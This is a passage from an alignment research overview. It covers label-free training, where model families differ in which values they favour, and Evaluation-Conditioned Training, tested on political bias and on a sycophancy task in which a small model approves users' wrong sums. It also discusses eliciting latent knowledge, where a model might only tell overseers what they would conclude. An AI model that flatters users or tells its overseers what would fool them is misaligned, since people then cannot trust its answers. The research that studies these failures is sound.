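The difference between the logarithms is positive if Llama gives the word a higher probability than Gemma does. Multiplying it by the average probability keeps out words that neither model would use. If Llama gives a word probability 0.6 and Gemma gives it 0.1, the score is $0.35 \times 1.79 = 0.63$. A nonsense word with probabilities of one in a million and one in ten billion has a larger difference in logarithms, 9.2, but a score of almost zero. In a comparison of two small chat models, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 possible answers, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of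 Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with the size of the models.

Human preference labels reduced the gap, but slowly. When Christian and colleagues trained reward models on identical data, the gap narrowed over the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Removing most of it took about 100,000 comparisons. With reward models built on a third family, Qwen, a gap remained even after that much training.

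These are one-word answers to a strange question, and nobody has shown that ICM would produce equally different labels with Llama and Gemma. On the moral benchmarks, where people broadly agree, ICM did well with models from three different developers. Still, the finding is a reason for caution about label-free training, which starts from a pretrained model and removes the human comparisons that would pull different models closer together. Switching to another pretrained model might be enough to change whether advice that stresses independence or advice that stresses family is judged more helpful.

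### Asking for an ideal evaluator

Another approach keeps the overseer's labels but tells the model what is wrong with them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) adds a description of the evaluator to each training example, then replaces it after training with a description of an ideal evaluator. The hope is that the model learns how its answers should depend on the evaluator, and can then work out what an evaluator better than any in the training data would want.

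They tried this on political writing by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on answers to political prompts from four points of view, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. In one version, each prompt included a label naming the point of view. A second version had shuffled labels, and a third had none. In the test, the prompts carried the label "UNBIASED", which had never appeared in training. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the model treated opposite sides of an issue equally well.

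| Training | Even-handed answers |
|---|---|
| None (the original chat model) | 82.0% |
| Biased answers, no labels | 49.8% |
| Biased answers, shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Biased answers, correct labels | 64.8% |

The correct labels prevented nearly half of the damage from the biased answers. The original model was still the most even-handed, but it also refused to answer more often. A related model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the training answers, so the judge may have favoured their style. Harris and colleagues treat the results as indicating only the direction of the effect.

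The second experiment was about sycophancy. A small Qwen model saw a one-digit sum with a user's proposed answer and had to say whether it was correct. The reward depended on how easily the evaluator was pleased, a number $s$ between 0.5 and 1.5:

| User's answer | Reward for "correct" | Reward for "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The larger of 1 and $s$ | 0 |
| Wrong | $s$ | 1 |

If the values of $s$ are spread evenly over this range, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 on average, the same as rejecting it. A model that isn't given $s$ therefore can't raise its average reward by checking the sum. If the prompt gives $s$ as 0.6, rejecting a wrong answer earns more, and if it gives $s$ as 1.4, agreeing does. After training, Harris and colleagues told the model that the evaluator could not be swayed, which corresponds to an $s$ of 0.

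The model then wrongly accepted the user's answer in 21.6% of cases, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. But results varied widely, and in three of the nine runs the model stayed as sycophantic as before. The test was also easier than the idea behind it suggests. Training already rewarded honesty for about half the range of $s$, so the model only had to keep behaving as it did towards the strictest evaluators it had seen.

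Harris and colleagues connect their method to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In the SmartVault example, $h(x)$ was what a person would conclude about the diamond and $z(x)$ was what the predictor's internal picture implied. A model trained with descriptions of evaluators learns to give $h_e(x)$, the conclusion of the evaluator $e$ described in the prompt. If that evaluator knew everything the model knows, $h_e(x)$ would equal $z(x)$. A human simulator would then give the same answers as a direct translator, and the overseer could get the truth by describing such an evaluator in the prompt.

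Whether the target moves to the model's truth depends on how the model represents an ideal evaluator. It might represent one as a very careful expert whom a perfect fake would still fool, because it would have fooled every careful expert in the training text. The overseer also has to know the labels' flaws to describe them. Harris and colleagues knew the slant of every article and the value of $s$ for every sum because they had chosen them, but a person who can't tell that a thief has tampered with the camera can't write a label that records the tampering.
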